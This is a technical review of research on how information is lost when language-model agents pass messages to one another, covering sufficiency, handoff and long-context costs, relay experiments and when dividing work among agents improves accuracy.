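The example is artificial. A language model can tell odd numbers from even ones, and no sensible sender would scramble the numbers like this. The sender could also have written 0 or 1, which is sufficient, much shorter and easy to read with a cutoff. The proof also assumes that the executor finds the right number in the raw context unhindered by the filler. So the theorem shows that some sufficient messages are unusable for some readers, but not how often this happens.

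Xie and colleagues tested the same point by replacing the plain field names and action words in messages with indirect labels. Accuracy fell by 13.5 percentage points on one benchmark, by 6 and 3.5 on two others, and not at all on a fourth. These losses were far from the theorem's limit.

*Computational Implications of Reducing Data to Sufficient Statistics* (Montanari, 2014) gives a more natural example. In a network of switches, connected switches tend, to a known degree, to take opposite positions. Each switch also has its own leaning towards on or off. The task is to estimate these leanings from many snapshots of the network. A message giving the share of snapshots in which each switch is on is sufficient. Yet if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, then for some networks no efficient algorithm can recover the leanings from these shares.

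The task is easy with the snapshots themselves. For each switch, the reader takes the snapshots in which all its neighbours are off and compares how often the switch is on and off. No efficient reader can do the task from the summary, even one that knows exactly how the sender wrote it. The result still concerns the hardest networks, and it does not show that ordinary summaries are hard to use.

### Three places to lose information

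A wrong action can have its cause at any of three stages, which Xie and colleagues treat as links in a Markov chain:

right action → context → message → what the executor takes in → its action.

*Externalisation loss* is relevant content that never enters the message. *Absorption loss* is content in the message that the executor does not take up. *Closure loss* is content the executor takes up but does not act on. If the four links after the right action have 1, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4 bits of mutual information with that action, the losses are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 bits respectively. The data-processing inequality guarantees that no loss is negative, and the losses add up in the same way as those along a chain of agents. In the example with odd and even numbers, nothing is lost before the message reaches the executor.

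Mutual information is a strange measure for the last step because it captures only how closely the executor's action depends on the right one, not whether the two match. An executor that always sent notice when it should stay, and stayed when it should send notice, would show no loss. Nobody can directly observe what an executor has taken in, either. Xie and colleagues therefore count two visible errors in their experiments: choosing the wrong target, such as a file or a tool, and choosing the wrong action for the right target.

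Tests can separate the stages in other ways. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* includes a control in which the final reader gets the full information, so any remaining errors must be the reader's own. *PerspectiveGap* (2026) cites a benchmark called Silo-Bench, in which agents sometimes exchange enough information but fail to combine it into a correct answer.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) counts failures of communication or deliberation in 456 records of agents at work. Agents failed to pass on relevant information clearly in only 29 records. They accepted weak reasoning or made poor use of strong evidence in 156, and understood the task or its terms differently in 98. In the largest group, with 186 records, agents contributed little or nothing, and some of them may also have had relevant information that they did not pass on.

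Omissions matter more in other systems. He, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, had small models summarise long documents for a larger model that answered questions. On clinical reports, enlarging the summariser from about 1 billion to 7 billion parameters raised accuracy by 60%, while enlarging the model that read the summaries from 70 billion to 405 billion raised it by 12%. In about a third of the summarisers' errors the summary contained no answer, in 30% it lacked necessary details, and in the rest it gave a wrong answer. When the answer is a fact in a document and the summary includes it, a capable reader probably has little more to do than find it.

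### One protocol, opposite effects

Xie and colleagues tested their framework on six benchmarks. The executor was Qwen3.5-9B, and the main agent was a Qwen model with about 80 billion parameters, whose messages could have at most 128 tokens. At each step the executor had to name a target and an action, and *joint accuracy* is the share of steps in which it got both right. The last column gives the results when the main agent was also Qwen3.5-9B.

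| Benchmark | Steps | Executor alone | With raw context | With larger model's message | With same-size model's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextBench (finding relevant code) | 480 | 63.3% | 29.4% | 77.5% | 56.5% |
| RepoBench (completing code) | 480 | 64.2% | 82.3% | 83.3% | 74.6% |
| SWE-bench Lite (fixing bugs) | 96 | 0% | 5.2% | 52.1% | 0% |
| τ-bench (customer service) | 72 | 13.9% | 16.7% | 13.9% | 16.7% |
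| ToolSandbox (using tools) | 72 | 88.9% | 90.3% | 65.3% | 91.7% |
| BFCL (calling functions) | 100 | 98.0% | 100% | 75.0% | 91.0% |

The same protocol raised accuracy from 63.3% to 77.5% on ContextBench but lowered it from 88.9% to 65.3% on ToolSandbox. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how much the executor could already see. In one ContextBench case, the executor alone chose a plausible but wrong file to repair, and the message named the right one. On ToolSandbox, the executor usually knew what to do without help. The ContextBench gain is well established, since a larger sample of 2,390 steps showed a gain of 17.1 points (95% confidence interval 14.2 to 20.1), but the ToolSandbox result rests on only 72 steps.

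Adding the raw context cut accuracy on ContextBench by more than half, which could not happen with an ideal reader. Long inputs can cause failures, but length does not fully explain this drop. In 100 steps where no condition used more than 8,192 input tokens, accuracy was still only 28% with the raw context, compared with 61% without it. The problem depends on the receiver, since five of six OpenAI models did better on the same benchmark with the raw context than alone.

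The sender matters just as much as the receiver. When the main agent was the same size as the executor, messages hurt performance on ContextBench and slightly helped on ToolSandbox, the opposite of the headline results. When GPT-5.4 wrote the messages and OpenAI models received them, every receiver improved on both benchmarks.

The harm on ToolSandbox may also have little to do with messages that are hard to use. In one published case, a user asks for the current temperature, and the executor, working alone, correctly names the weather tool. The main agent tells it that the tool has already run and that it should read the reply. The executor understands this bad advice and follows it, and the benchmark counts the result as wrong.

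Shortening messages can also improve accuracy. In a comparison of message formats, a limit of 32 tokens brought accuracy on ToolSandbox to 100%. In another test, three OpenAI models saw only the first part of stored messages on 20 difficult steps. As they saw more of the advice, their average accuracy on ToolSandbox fell from 88.3% with 4 tokens to 25% with 128. The sample deliberately favoured steps on which the sender had failed, so it exaggerates the effect.

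### Replayed messages and stronger senders

Xie and colleagues gave eight receivers identical messages from DeepSeek-V3.1 on ContextBench to isolate the receiver's part in the loss. The table shows five of these receivers.

| Receiver | Right target | Right action, given the right target | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.2% | 98.9% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.8% | 98.9% | 72.8% |
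| Qwen3.5-397B | 71.7% | 92.6% | 68.5% |
| GLM-5 | 74.1% | 54.5% | 38.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 61.3% | 5.3% | 3.6% |

The figures in a row do not always multiply exactly, because the columns cover slightly different sets of steps. GLM-5 found the right target as often as the best receivers but often chose the wrong action, which Xie and colleagues classify as closure loss. In their published example, GLM-5 chose to read the right file when the expected action was to edit it. Its stated reason was to examine the code before making the fix, as many programmers would. A single-step test cannot show whether GLM-5 would have made the right edit one step later.

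The scoring also explains the executor's zero on SWE-bench Lite. The executor usually named the right file, but in two of three runs it chose to read or run a test at all 96 steps, when the correct action was an edit. Some of the message's apparent benefit may therefore come from telling the executor to edit.

Replacing the same-size main agent with the stronger one raised accuracy by 52 points on SWE-bench Lite, 21 on ContextBench and 9 on RepoBench. It lowered accuracy by 3 points on τ-bench, 16 on BFCL and 26 on ToolSandbox. The SWE-bench Lite figure is misleading, because the executor's message field was mostly empty in the runs with the same-size main agent.

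Xie and colleagues fitted a line to 41 combinations of models and benchmarks and found that a stronger sender tended to help when the executor working alone was less than about 63% accurate (95% confidence interval 55% to 71%). Leaving out SWE-bench Lite barely changed this result. Their theorem about the threshold assumes that the benefit of a stronger sender changes sign exactly once as the executor's need for help grows, so the evidence for a threshold must come from the data. Of the 38 combinations with any effect, 34 fit a single change of sign. But an executor that is already right 98% of the time has almost nothing to gain from any message, so many theories would predict a pattern like this. τ-bench is an exception to the pattern, because the executor was right only 13.9% of the time and the stronger sender still did not help.

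### What the tax identity explains

The identity follows from adding and subtracting the best executor's error and regrouping the terms, so it holds for any message and any set of executors, and no experiment could contradict it. The experiments measure only the difference between gain and tax. On ToolSandbox, the message lowered accuracy by 23.6 points, which could mean no gain and a tax of 23.6 points, or a gain of 10 and a tax of 33.6. The split depends on which executors count as being of the same kind.

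The best executor can always ignore a message, so the gain is never negative, and the tax must be at least as large as any harm the message does. The tax therefore includes harm from every cause, including confusing formats and clear but wrong advice. A designer would fix a confusing format by rewriting the message and wrong advice by improving the sender, but can't tell from the identity which fix is needed.

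Measuring the gain separately would explain more. One could train an executor of the same kind on many messages whose right actions are known and see how low its error falls on new cases. Xu and colleagues prove that usable information can be estimated from samples in this way, with a known margin of error, if the set of prediction rules is not too rich. Xie and colleagues' main proxy for the gain instead assigns 0.5 bits to a right answer from the executor, 3 to a partly right one and 6 to a wrong one, then compares the values with and without the message. It therefore reflects the actual executor's performance, which already includes the tax.

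They also built a program that decides at each step whether to send a message, the raw context or nothing, using estimates of gain, tax and cost. On 300 ContextBench steps, it used about half as many tokens as sending a message every time, but its accuracy was 73.7% rather than 78.7%. Removing the tax estimate changed none of its 300 choices. Without the gain estimate, it never sent anything and accuracy fell to 65%.

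### Choosing messages by the risk of misinterpretation

In *Prospective Interpretation Risk*, Yang, Deen and colleagues (2026) study failures caused by the receiver misunderstanding the task. They define *interpretation risk* as the probability that a given receiver reconstructs a task other than the one the sender intended. If the question is "Who designed this building?", a receiver that answers with a profession has misinterpreted the question, while one that names the wrong architect has understood it but answered incorrectly.

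Nobody can observe which task a model has in mind, so the test was multiple-choice. The receiver saw a message and chose between the intended task, a similar but different one, and "none of these or unclear". Across 6,629 questions, the error rates of five open-weight models ranged from 1.7% to 10.7%. Nemotron had the highest rate, but most of its excess errors occurred when the intended task was listed last, so part of the gap comes from the test itself. When the intended task came first or second, the models' error rates still differed by a factor of 3.8.

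Yang and colleagues then had a language model write four new versions of each of 1,579 messages, guided by which features of the wording had been associated with errors. A separate check removed versions that changed the task, and a formula picked the remaining version with the lowest predicted risk. The error rate on the test fell from 4.16% to 2.31%, while rewriting without this guidance lowered it only to 3.85%. Nearly all of the improvement came from keeping the question and adding a line that stated what kind of answer it wanted. This repair appeared in 97% of the changed messages and helped every receiver.

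The sender therefore gained little from knowing who the receiver was. With the receiver's true identity, the error rate was practically the same, at 2.30%. This fits a theorem in the paper that information about the receiver has value only if it changes which message is best. Suppose two receivers are equally likely, and they misread message A 10% and 2% of the time. If they misread message B 5% and 1% of the time, B is best for both, so knowing the receiver would not change the sender's choice. If they instead misread B 5% and 6% of the time, B is still better on average, at 5.5% compared with 6% for A. But a sender that knew the receiver would send B to the first and A to the second, for an average of 3.5%.

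The multiple-choice test and the actual answers came from separate calls to the model and were only loosely related, with about a third of the test errors accompanying correct answers. Guided messages were clearly better at conveying the task in the test, but they did not lead to more correct answers than unguided rewriting. Guided rewriting lowered the share of wrong answers from 59.3% to 58.3%, and unguided rewriting lowered it to 58.2%.

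## Long contexts against lossy handoffs: when dividing the work pays

Language models often do worse when they read more, though an ideal reader never would. Splitting a long task among several agents can therefore help, even though their messages lose information. Published results seem to conflict on this point. Ao and colleagues prove that a team with common evidence cannot beat one ideal decision maker. Tran and Kiela (2026) reach a similar conclusion for a single agent that uses its context perfectly, but in their tests the team did better than the single agent when they heavily corrupted the context. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, completed a puzzle of more than a million moves by giving every move to a fresh agent.

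*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026), whose results Anchan and Sen summarise, reports that asking one model the same question several times and taking the most common answer beat six automated multi-agent frameworks on almost every test, often at less than a tenth of the cost. But on one task, where investors' transactions were buried in long tables of prices, a division of labour designed by an expert raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5 and cost about 16% more.

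Anchan and Sen attribute much of the conflict to what each theory holds fixed. Their October 2026 paper models the harm from both long contexts and handoffs, and in that model either the single agent or the team can do better.

### The attention tax and the handoff tax

In this model a task is a chain of L steps, and it succeeds only if every step does. The chance ε that a step fails depends on the number of tokens in the agent's context and on its thinking budget, which is the same for both systems. Given these two quantities, steps fail independently, so their success probabilities multiply. To turn the products into sums, Anchan and Sen measure the cost of a step as

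g = −ln(1 − ε).

A task with total cost G, measured in nats, succeeds with probability e^(−G). When G is small, the failure rate is close to G, so a cost of 0.02 nats means a failure rate of about 2%.

A single agent keeps its whole record in context. If the task statement has c₀ tokens and each step adds k, its context at step t is c₀ + kt. In the team, each agent takes m steps and then writes a summary of s tokens for its successor, which starts with a context of c₀ + s. The attention tax at a given step is the single agent's loss minus the fresh agent's loss on the same step. The handoff tax, h, is the extra loss from starting with a summary, after removing the effect of context length. The team incurs it at every handoff.

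The handoff tax resembles communication loss, but it describes the actual agents, so it includes the effect of their misreadings. Anchan and Sen assume the tax is never negative, although it could be if a summary is easier to use than the full record.

### The crossover depth

Their example is an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. The task statement is 1,000 tokens long, each transaction adds 400 tokens, and a summary is 300 tokens long. The loss per step rises with the context length c as g(c) = 0.002 + 0.000005c, and each handoff adds a loss of 0.02 nats. With these invented figures, a single agent fails on about 1% of first transactions, 5% of 22nd transactions and 19% of 100th transactions.

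Let λ be the slope of the cost curve, here 0.000005 per token. If every agent in the team handles a single transaction, the attention tax at step t is λ[k(t − 1) − s]. Adding this up from step 2 to step L gives what the team saves, (L − 1)(λkL/2 − λs), while its L − 1 handoffs cost (L − 1)h. The team therefore wins when

L > 2(h + λs)/(λk).

In the example, the right-hand side is 2 × (0.02 + 0.0015)/0.002 = 21.5, so the team does better at depths of 22 or more. Each handoff helps more than it hurts from the twelfth transaction on, but the team needs another ten transactions to make up for the earlier handoffs.

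Handing off after every transaction is wasteful, though. In a long task, the part of the cost per step that depends on m is roughly λkm/2 + h/m. The first term grows because each agent's context gets longer, and the second shrinks because there are fewer handoffs. The sum is smallest at

m* = √(2h/(λk)),

which is √20, or about 4.5 transactions. The table applies the full formula to a ledger of 100.

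| Transactions per agent | Handoffs | Total cost (nats) | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 3.03 | 4.8% |
| 2 | 49 | 2.13 | 11.9% |
| 5 | 19 | 1.82 | 16.2% |
| 10 | 9 | 2.12 | 12.1% |
| 20 | 4 | 3.00 | 5.0% |
| 100 (a single agent) | 0 | 10.80 | 0.002% |

The crossover also depends on how the team divides the work. Agents that handle four transactions each already beat the single agent at a depth of 8.

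Even the best division in the table fails five times out of six, because fresh agents make mistakes too. This may also explain why the expert's design, which helped GPT-5 so much, raised the weaker GPT-4o's score only from 22.1 to 22.6, since shorter contexts do little for a model that already fails often on short ones.

If the curve is flat, the attention tax is zero at every step and there is no crossover. A fresh agent has no advantage, and each handoff can only lower the success rate, so a single agent does at least as well at any depth, however the work is divided. This agrees with the dominance theorem, whose ideal decision maker has a flat curve. Anchan and Sen call the correspondence an analogy because the theorem concerns Bayes risk, while their model concerns the success rates of actual agents.

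If the curve rises and then levels off, whether dividing the work helps depends on how much a fresh agent reduces the loss over its whole run. In one of the paper's examples, a fresh agent reduces the loss by at most 0.163 nats on its first step, while a handoff adds 0.204, so dividing the work among one-step agents never helps. Two-step agents reduce the loss on both steps for each handoff, and dividing the work among them first helps at a depth of 26.

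### The ledger experiment

Anchan and Sen then tested the model on generated ledgers that started with a balance of 50,000. The agent had to report the new balance after every transaction. Some transactions were deposits, withdrawals or percentage fees. Others put an amount on hold, released a hold, or reversed a deposit or withdrawal. Releases and reversals gave only the number of a transaction three to twelve steps back, so the agent had to find the amount in its context or in a handoff note. Filler text brought each transaction to about 400 tokens.

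Both systems used gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, with at most 512 output tokens per step. The single agent worked in one growing conversation. In the team, each agent handled five transactions and then wrote a note with the balance, all open holds and the last twelve transactions. Both systems processed the same 100 ledgers at each depth.

The single agent's failure rate per step rose from 2.7% with under 2,000 tokens of context to 71% with over 36,000. Anchan and Sen left the fee steps out of the prediction because a fee is a percentage of the balance, so one earlier mistake makes every later fee wrong.

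A separate test measured the handoff tax on 100 other ledgers. An agent worked through twelve transactions, and the model then did the next five twice, once in the same conversation and once from a note. It failed on 5.2% of the scored steps when it continued the conversation and on 2.0% when it started from a note of the length used in the main test. Starting from the note cut the context from about 6,200 tokens to 1,600. According to the curve, that alone should have saved 0.172 nats over the five transactions. The actual saving was 0.026 nats smaller, and this difference is the handoff tax on those steps. One note in 100 also failed to carry the balance forward correctly, which adds 0.010 nats to the tax.

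With a total handoff tax of 0.036 nats, the model predicted a crossover at a depth of 10 and a best chunk size of 4.8 transactions, close to the five already chosen. The table shows how often each system got every scored step right and how often it reached the correct final balance. In the first two pairs of columns, the team also had to carry the balance correctly across every handoff.

| Depth | Predicted: single | Predicted: team | Observed: single | Observed: team | Final balance: single | Final balance: team |
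|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 61% | 50% | 69% | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 1% | 27% | 6% | 24% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 7% | 0% | 11% | 0% | 10% |

The team won at every depth, and no prediction missed by more than 9 percentage points. The single agent's results are not an independent test of the predictions, because the curve came from the same 17,000 steps. The team's results are a better test because none of them were used to make the predictions, but Anchan and Sen settled the details of the analysis only after all the runs had finished.

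The experiment supports the attention part of the model much better than the handoff part. The 95% interval for the handoff tax, −0.10 to 0.18 nats, includes zero, and the interval for the crossover runs from 6 to 27. At a depth of 100, the model predicted a team success rate of 7% with the handoff tax and would have predicted roughly 14% without it. The observed rate was 11%, between the two. All three depths were above the predicted crossover, so the prediction that the single agent wins on shorter ledgers is still untested.

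The task suited handoffs unusually well because no transaction referred back more than twelve steps. The note listed the last twelve transactions and every open hold, so a correctly written note contained everything later agents could need. The designer of the contract pipeline has no such guarantee, because a clause on page 3 may matter on page 90.

The team and the single agent also used different amounts of computation, even though their budgets per step were equal. At a depth of 20, the team generated twice as many tokens as the single agent, mostly in its notes. At a depth of 100, the two generated about the same number, but the single agent read ten times as much because it reread its growing record at every step.

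Another model or task could have a much flatter curve. In a pilot, Anchan and Sen gave the same model arithmetic problems preceded by up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant prose. The share of wrong numbers stayed between 3.5% and 6%, with no clear trend. But the share of replies without the required answer line rose from 0 to 25.5%, though 47 of those 51 replies had the right number. Whether dividing the work would help here depends on whether a missing line counts as a failure. Repeating the instruction next to the question might restore the missing lines without any handoff.

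### Context removed and information lost

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, describe the same trade-off with the information bottleneck. Let M be everything in one agent's context, m the message it sends, X the next agent's instructions and Y what that agent has to work out. They score a message by I(M; m) − β I(m; Y | X), where lower is better. If the agent forwards its whole context, the score is H(M) − β I(M; Y | X). Subtracting one from the other gives

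gain = H(M | m) − βΔ.

The first term is the context removed, measured as the uncertainty about M that remains after reading m. Δ is the relevant information lost, the same conditional mutual information that measures communication loss under log loss. Yu and colleagues interpret the weight β as the capability of the receiving model, reasoning that a strong model handles clutter well and is therefore hurt more by omissions.

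This gain is a difference between two scores, and nothing in the derivation connects it to accuracy. The first term counts every removed detail, including incidental wording. If a context contains 10,000 bits and the message keeps 500 but omits 5 relevant ones, the gain is 9,500 − 5β, which is positive as long as β is below 1,900. Since the relevant information lost is part of the context removed, no message can have a negative gain unless β is above 1. The theory therefore cannot predict harm without a value for β. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not estimate one and treat β as a qualitative parameter.

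Yu and colleagues compared a team with a single agent that follows the same plan but keeps the full context. They judged from each task's structure how much a message would have to carry. The 18 comparisons cover three models and five benchmarks, one of which has two measures. The figures are the team's lead in points on a scale of 100.

| Task | What a message must carry | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.5-27B |
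|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | Little | +19.4 | +15.7 | +2.3 |
| WideSearch (collecting facts) | Little | +7.9 | +6.3 | +2.8 |
| TravelPlanner, common sense | Little | +1.1 | +18.3 | +2.8 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | More | +8.0 | +8.6 | −0.3 |
| TravelPlanner, hard constraints | More | +1.7 | +16.1 | −23.3 |
| WorkBench (office software) | A great deal | −0.5 | −8.6 | −1.4 |

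In the nine comparisons where messages need to carry little information, every gain is positive, as the theory predicts. In the other nine, either a gain or a loss would fit the theory for some value of β. The strongest model gains less than the weakest in five of the six rows, but the gains decline steadily from left to right in only two. Some differences are tiny, such as the −0.5 on WorkBench, which amounts to one task in 210.

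The plan often hurt the single agent, so comparing the team with a single agent that has the plan overstates the team's advantage. With GPT-4o-mini on WebShop, the team succeeded in 30.3% of cases, 8.6 points more than the single agent with the plan, but a single agent without the plan succeeded in 35.3%. With the strongest model on ALFWorld, the single agent without the plan also did slightly better than the team, at 90.3% against 89.5%.

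A more direct test removed needed information from the messages and changed nothing else. On ALFWorld, removing the object's location and state lowered success by 1.5 points for the two weaker models and 5.2 for the strongest. These drops confirm that losing information hurts, but they are small given that the messages existed to convey those facts. A likely reason is that the second agent could look for the object and recover the information from the environment.

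Earlier evidence also suggests that more capable models gain less from teams. *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (2025) found that the accuracy advantage of multi-agent systems shrank from 10% to 3% with newer models, although the multi-agent systems read 4 to 220 times as many input tokens as single agents. A rising β would explain the smaller advantage, but so would a flatter curve in Anchan and Sen's model, and their explanation has the advantage of a measurable curve.

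### A million steps without an error

Meyerson and colleagues solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves, and one wrong move counts as failure. In earlier tests, leading models almost always failed beyond five or six disks.

Each agent in the new system made one move. Its prompt contained a strategy for the puzzle, the positions of all the disks and the previous move, and it returned its own move and the resulting positions. Several copies of GPT-4.1-mini answered at every step until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and all the errors are the same wrong move, the answer that first leads by k votes is right with probability

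1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, requiring a lead of two votes would give a 35% chance of finishing without a mistake, and requiring a lead of three would raise it to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

The formula assumes independent errors. Errors on most steps fit that assumption, but one step took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, which reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. Voting also works better with short assignments, because votes agree only when their whole sequences of moves match. At the same error rate, giving each agent 10,000 moves would multiply the expected cost by more than 10,000.

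The run is consistent with the dominance theorem because its messages are sufficient. Under a fixed strategy, the next move depends only on the disk positions and the previous move, and the agents pass on both in full. Anchan and Sen show that in a run this long, a handoff tax of 0.00001 nats would cut the chance of success to about 0.003%, however reliable the votes were.

Few long tasks have such a compact state, and the agents did not have to find the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues note that a short program can solve the puzzle, and that they wanted to test reliable execution separately from insight. The run also combines short contexts with voting. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) attributes its success to both together, and a comparison with a single unaided agent cannot show how much each contributed.

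### Depth, width and free attempts

Tang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Task Complexity in Evaluating LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, prove that a team's relative advantage grows with the depth and the width of a task. Depth, d, is the number of steps, and width, w, is the number of different skills that each step requires. If each skill works with probability q, a single agent succeeds with probability q^(wd). The team has N agents that answer each step independently, and an aggregator that picks the right answer with probability r if at least one agent has found it. In the form that the proofs use, the team succeeds with probability

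[r(1 − (1 − q^w)^N)]^d.

With three agents, one skill with q = 0.9 and an aggregator with r = 0.95, the team succeeds 59% of the time at a depth of 10, compared with 35% for a single agent. At a depth of 50, the team succeeds 7.3% of the time and the single agent 0.5%. The ratio between the two success rates grows without limit as depth increases, but the team's own success rate becomes very low. At a depth of 200, it succeeds about 40,000 times as often as the single agent, but only once in 35,000 attempts. Greater width has a limited effect, because three agents can find the right answer to a step at most three times as often as one. The team also needs a good aggregator. If r were 0.9, the team would do slightly worse than the single agent.

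In this model, the single agent does not get worse as its context grows, and the team loses nothing at handoffs. Anchan and Sen therefore read it as a theorem about repeated attempts that use no resources and fail independently, not about dividing the work. They compare N attempts with one agent that thinks N times as long. With enough attempts, a vote wins if the cases that most attempts get wrong are rarer than the cases that one agent would still get wrong after unlimited thinking. Suppose each attempt fails 5.5% of the time and the errors have a correlation of 0.12. Depending on how the errors cluster, a vote among very many attempts could still fail up to 3.1% of the time. The vote is sure to beat longer thinking only if unlimited thinking would fail more often than that.

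Tang and colleagues tested their claims with Qwen2.5-32B on arithmetic problems and short essays, comparing one agent's answer with a debate among a team of several. The team's advantage grew with depth and width, and more strongly with depth. But the team used more computation than the single agent, and the depth of the arithmetic problems ranged only from 2 to 4.

### The assumptions that separate the results

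| Result | One agent in a long context | Handoffs | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ao and colleagues | Ideal at any length | May lose information | Not counted |
| Tran and Kiela, main theorem | Uses all of it | May lose information | Equal thinking tokens |
| Tang and colleagues | As reliable as in a short one | Lose nothing | Extra attempts are free |
| Meyerson and colleagues | Gets worse | Pass on the full state | Counts the cost of votes |
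| Yu and colleagues | Clutter hurts weak models more | May lose information | Same maximum number of steps |
| Anchan and Sen | Gets worse at a measurable rate | Cost a measurable amount | Equal budget per step |

The dominance results and the million-step run differ in the first two columns. Ao and colleagues, and Tran and Kiela in their main theorem, assume that a long context does not harm the reader, so handoffs can only hurt. In the million-step run by Meyerson and colleagues, the reader gets worse as its context grows, and the task's state fits into a short message. Tang and colleagues also assume that a long context does no harm, but their team wins because its extra attempts are not counted against it.

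The same tradeoff applies to a single agent that clears its context from time to time and continues from its own notes. It loses information as it would in a handoff to another agent, but avoids the loss of accuracy that comes with a long context. In Anchan and Sen's model, such an agent counts as a divided system.

### How much agents must communicate to save time

Dividing the work can also save time, because agents can work in parallel. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much communication this takes. The agents are idealised transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, and they follow their procedures without mistakes. Each of the w agents receives an equal share of the N input items. The table leaves out constant factors.

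| Task | Total work | Waiting time | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall: look up one fact | w | Constant | Constant |
| State tracking: follow a series of changes | N | N/w + log w | w |
| Multi-hop reasoning: chain k lookups | wk | k | k |

A team cannot do a task with substantially less total work than one agent, because a single agent could do each agent's work in turn. A team also needs to communicate to save much time. If the communication a task requires does not grow with the length of the input or the number of agents, one agent can already do the task in a fixed number of steps.

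State tracking benefits most from dividing the work. To decide whether a list of 1,024 digits contains an odd number of ones, a single agent needs about 1,024 steps. Thirty-two agents can each check 32 digits at the same time and then combine their results in pairs over five rounds, which takes about 37 steps. Each result is a single bit, which contains everything the next agent needs. If every agent instead read the whole list and voted after a similarly short calculation, the number of agents needed would grow exponentially with some power of the list's length.

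A question such as "Who is the boss of the friend of George?" is different, because the second lookup has to wait for the first. In the worst case, the facts are spread over different agents, so every lookup needs a message and adding agents saves no time. The team can still hold more facts than fit into one agent's context.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested these procedures with Llama-3.3-70B. When agents had to find one sentence in documents of 10,000 to 100,000 words, a vote among agents that each read everything always failed at 5 of the 121 combinations of length and position. Agents that divided the text never fell below 70% accuracy. On chained questions, agents that exchanged one lookup at a time generally beat the vote, and their lead grew with the number of hops. With four hops, the vote sometimes did better. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suspect that in those cases the risk of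 a mistake in one of the rounds outweighed the difficulty of searching a longer text, much as handoffs do more harm than good below the crossover depth.

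## Relay and equal-budget experiments with language models

The dominance theorem concerns an ideal reasoner, so experiments with language models cannot refute it. They can show whether real teams lose accuracy for the reason the theory gives, which is that messages omit or distort evidence. Such experiments must change only the messages, keep the evidence and computation fixed, and separate errors caused by lossy messages from errors the receiving agent makes in reading them. Few published experiments do all of this.

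### Relaying exam questions

Ao and colleagues used 200 four-option multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used exam for language models. A single agent read the question, reasoned step by step and chose an answer. In the relays, the first agent read the question and wrote two or three paragraphs about it. Each later agent read only the previous agent's message, and the last one chose an answer.

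| Agents | GPT-4.1-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| One | 90.7% | 89.9% |
| Two | 41.2% | not tested |
| Three | 43.5% | 37.0% |
| Five | 22.5% | not tested |

The relays added no information and did much worse than the single agent, which agrees with the theory. But the design made a large drop almost inevitable. The later agents saw neither the question nor the options, and the prompt told the first agent to analyse the question without answering it. If the analysis did not list the options with their letters, the last agent could know the right answer without knowing its letter. Naming one of four letters takes 2 bits, so a first agent that was free to answer could have passed its answer on without loss. The experiment therefore shows what is lost under one particular instruction, and provides little evidence about relays whose first agent tries to be helpful. A control that forwarded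 the question word for word would have separated the drop caused by missing information from the drop caused by the later agents' own mistakes.

Three agents did slightly better than two. The middle agent may have helped by reasoning through the choices first, although an ideal last agent could not gain from having the first message reworked. The difference may also be noise. Ao and colleagues report margins of error between 1 and 3 points for the relays, calculated as if repeated runs on one question were independent. The margin for predicting the score on a new set of 200 questions could be as large as 7 points.

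With five agents, accuracy was 22.5%, below the 25% expected from random guessing. This may be no worse than blind guessing, because on 200 questions with randomly placed answers, an agent that always wrote the same letter would typically score about 3 points above or below 25%. If the shortfall is real, lost information cannot explain it, since an ideal reader with an empty message could still guess. A real agent can do worse than guess, for example if it fails to name a letter or trusts a wrong answer from an earlier agent.

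Ao and colleagues also measured, for each question, the divergence between the single agent's probabilities for the four letters and those of the last agent in the relay, and compared it with the loss of accuracy. The correlation was 0.72 for three agents and 0.44 for five. This fits Theorem 8, which equates distortion with communication loss, but these probabilities are only stand-ins for posteriors, and the divergence and the accuracy loss are related by construction. The single agent usually puts nearly all its probability on the right letter, so the divergence and the relay's accuracy both depend almost entirely on the probability that the relay gives to that letter. The divergence is about 0.32 bits when the relay gives the right letter 80% and is usually right, but about 3.32 bits when it gives that letter 10% and is usually wrong. The correlation would appear even if the message had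 lost nothing and the last agent had simply misread it.

Another three-agent relay passed on probabilities instead of prose. The first agent wrote only four numbers, and the last agent picked the answer letter with the highest probability. On 50 questions, this relay was right 75.2% of the time and the prose relay 58.1%. Ao and colleagues attribute the gap to the format of the messages, but the content differed too. Writing down the probabilities amounts to answering the question, which the prose relay's prompt forbade. A fairer comparison would let the agent in the prose relay state an answer and how sure it is.

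Many of the remaining errors in the probability relay may have arisen when the first agent chose its four numbers, since four numbers are easy to copy. That agent had to write them down immediately, whereas the single agent could reason first. The 50 questions also seem unrepresentative of the full set, on which the same prose relay was right only 43.5% of the time.

### New information from a tool

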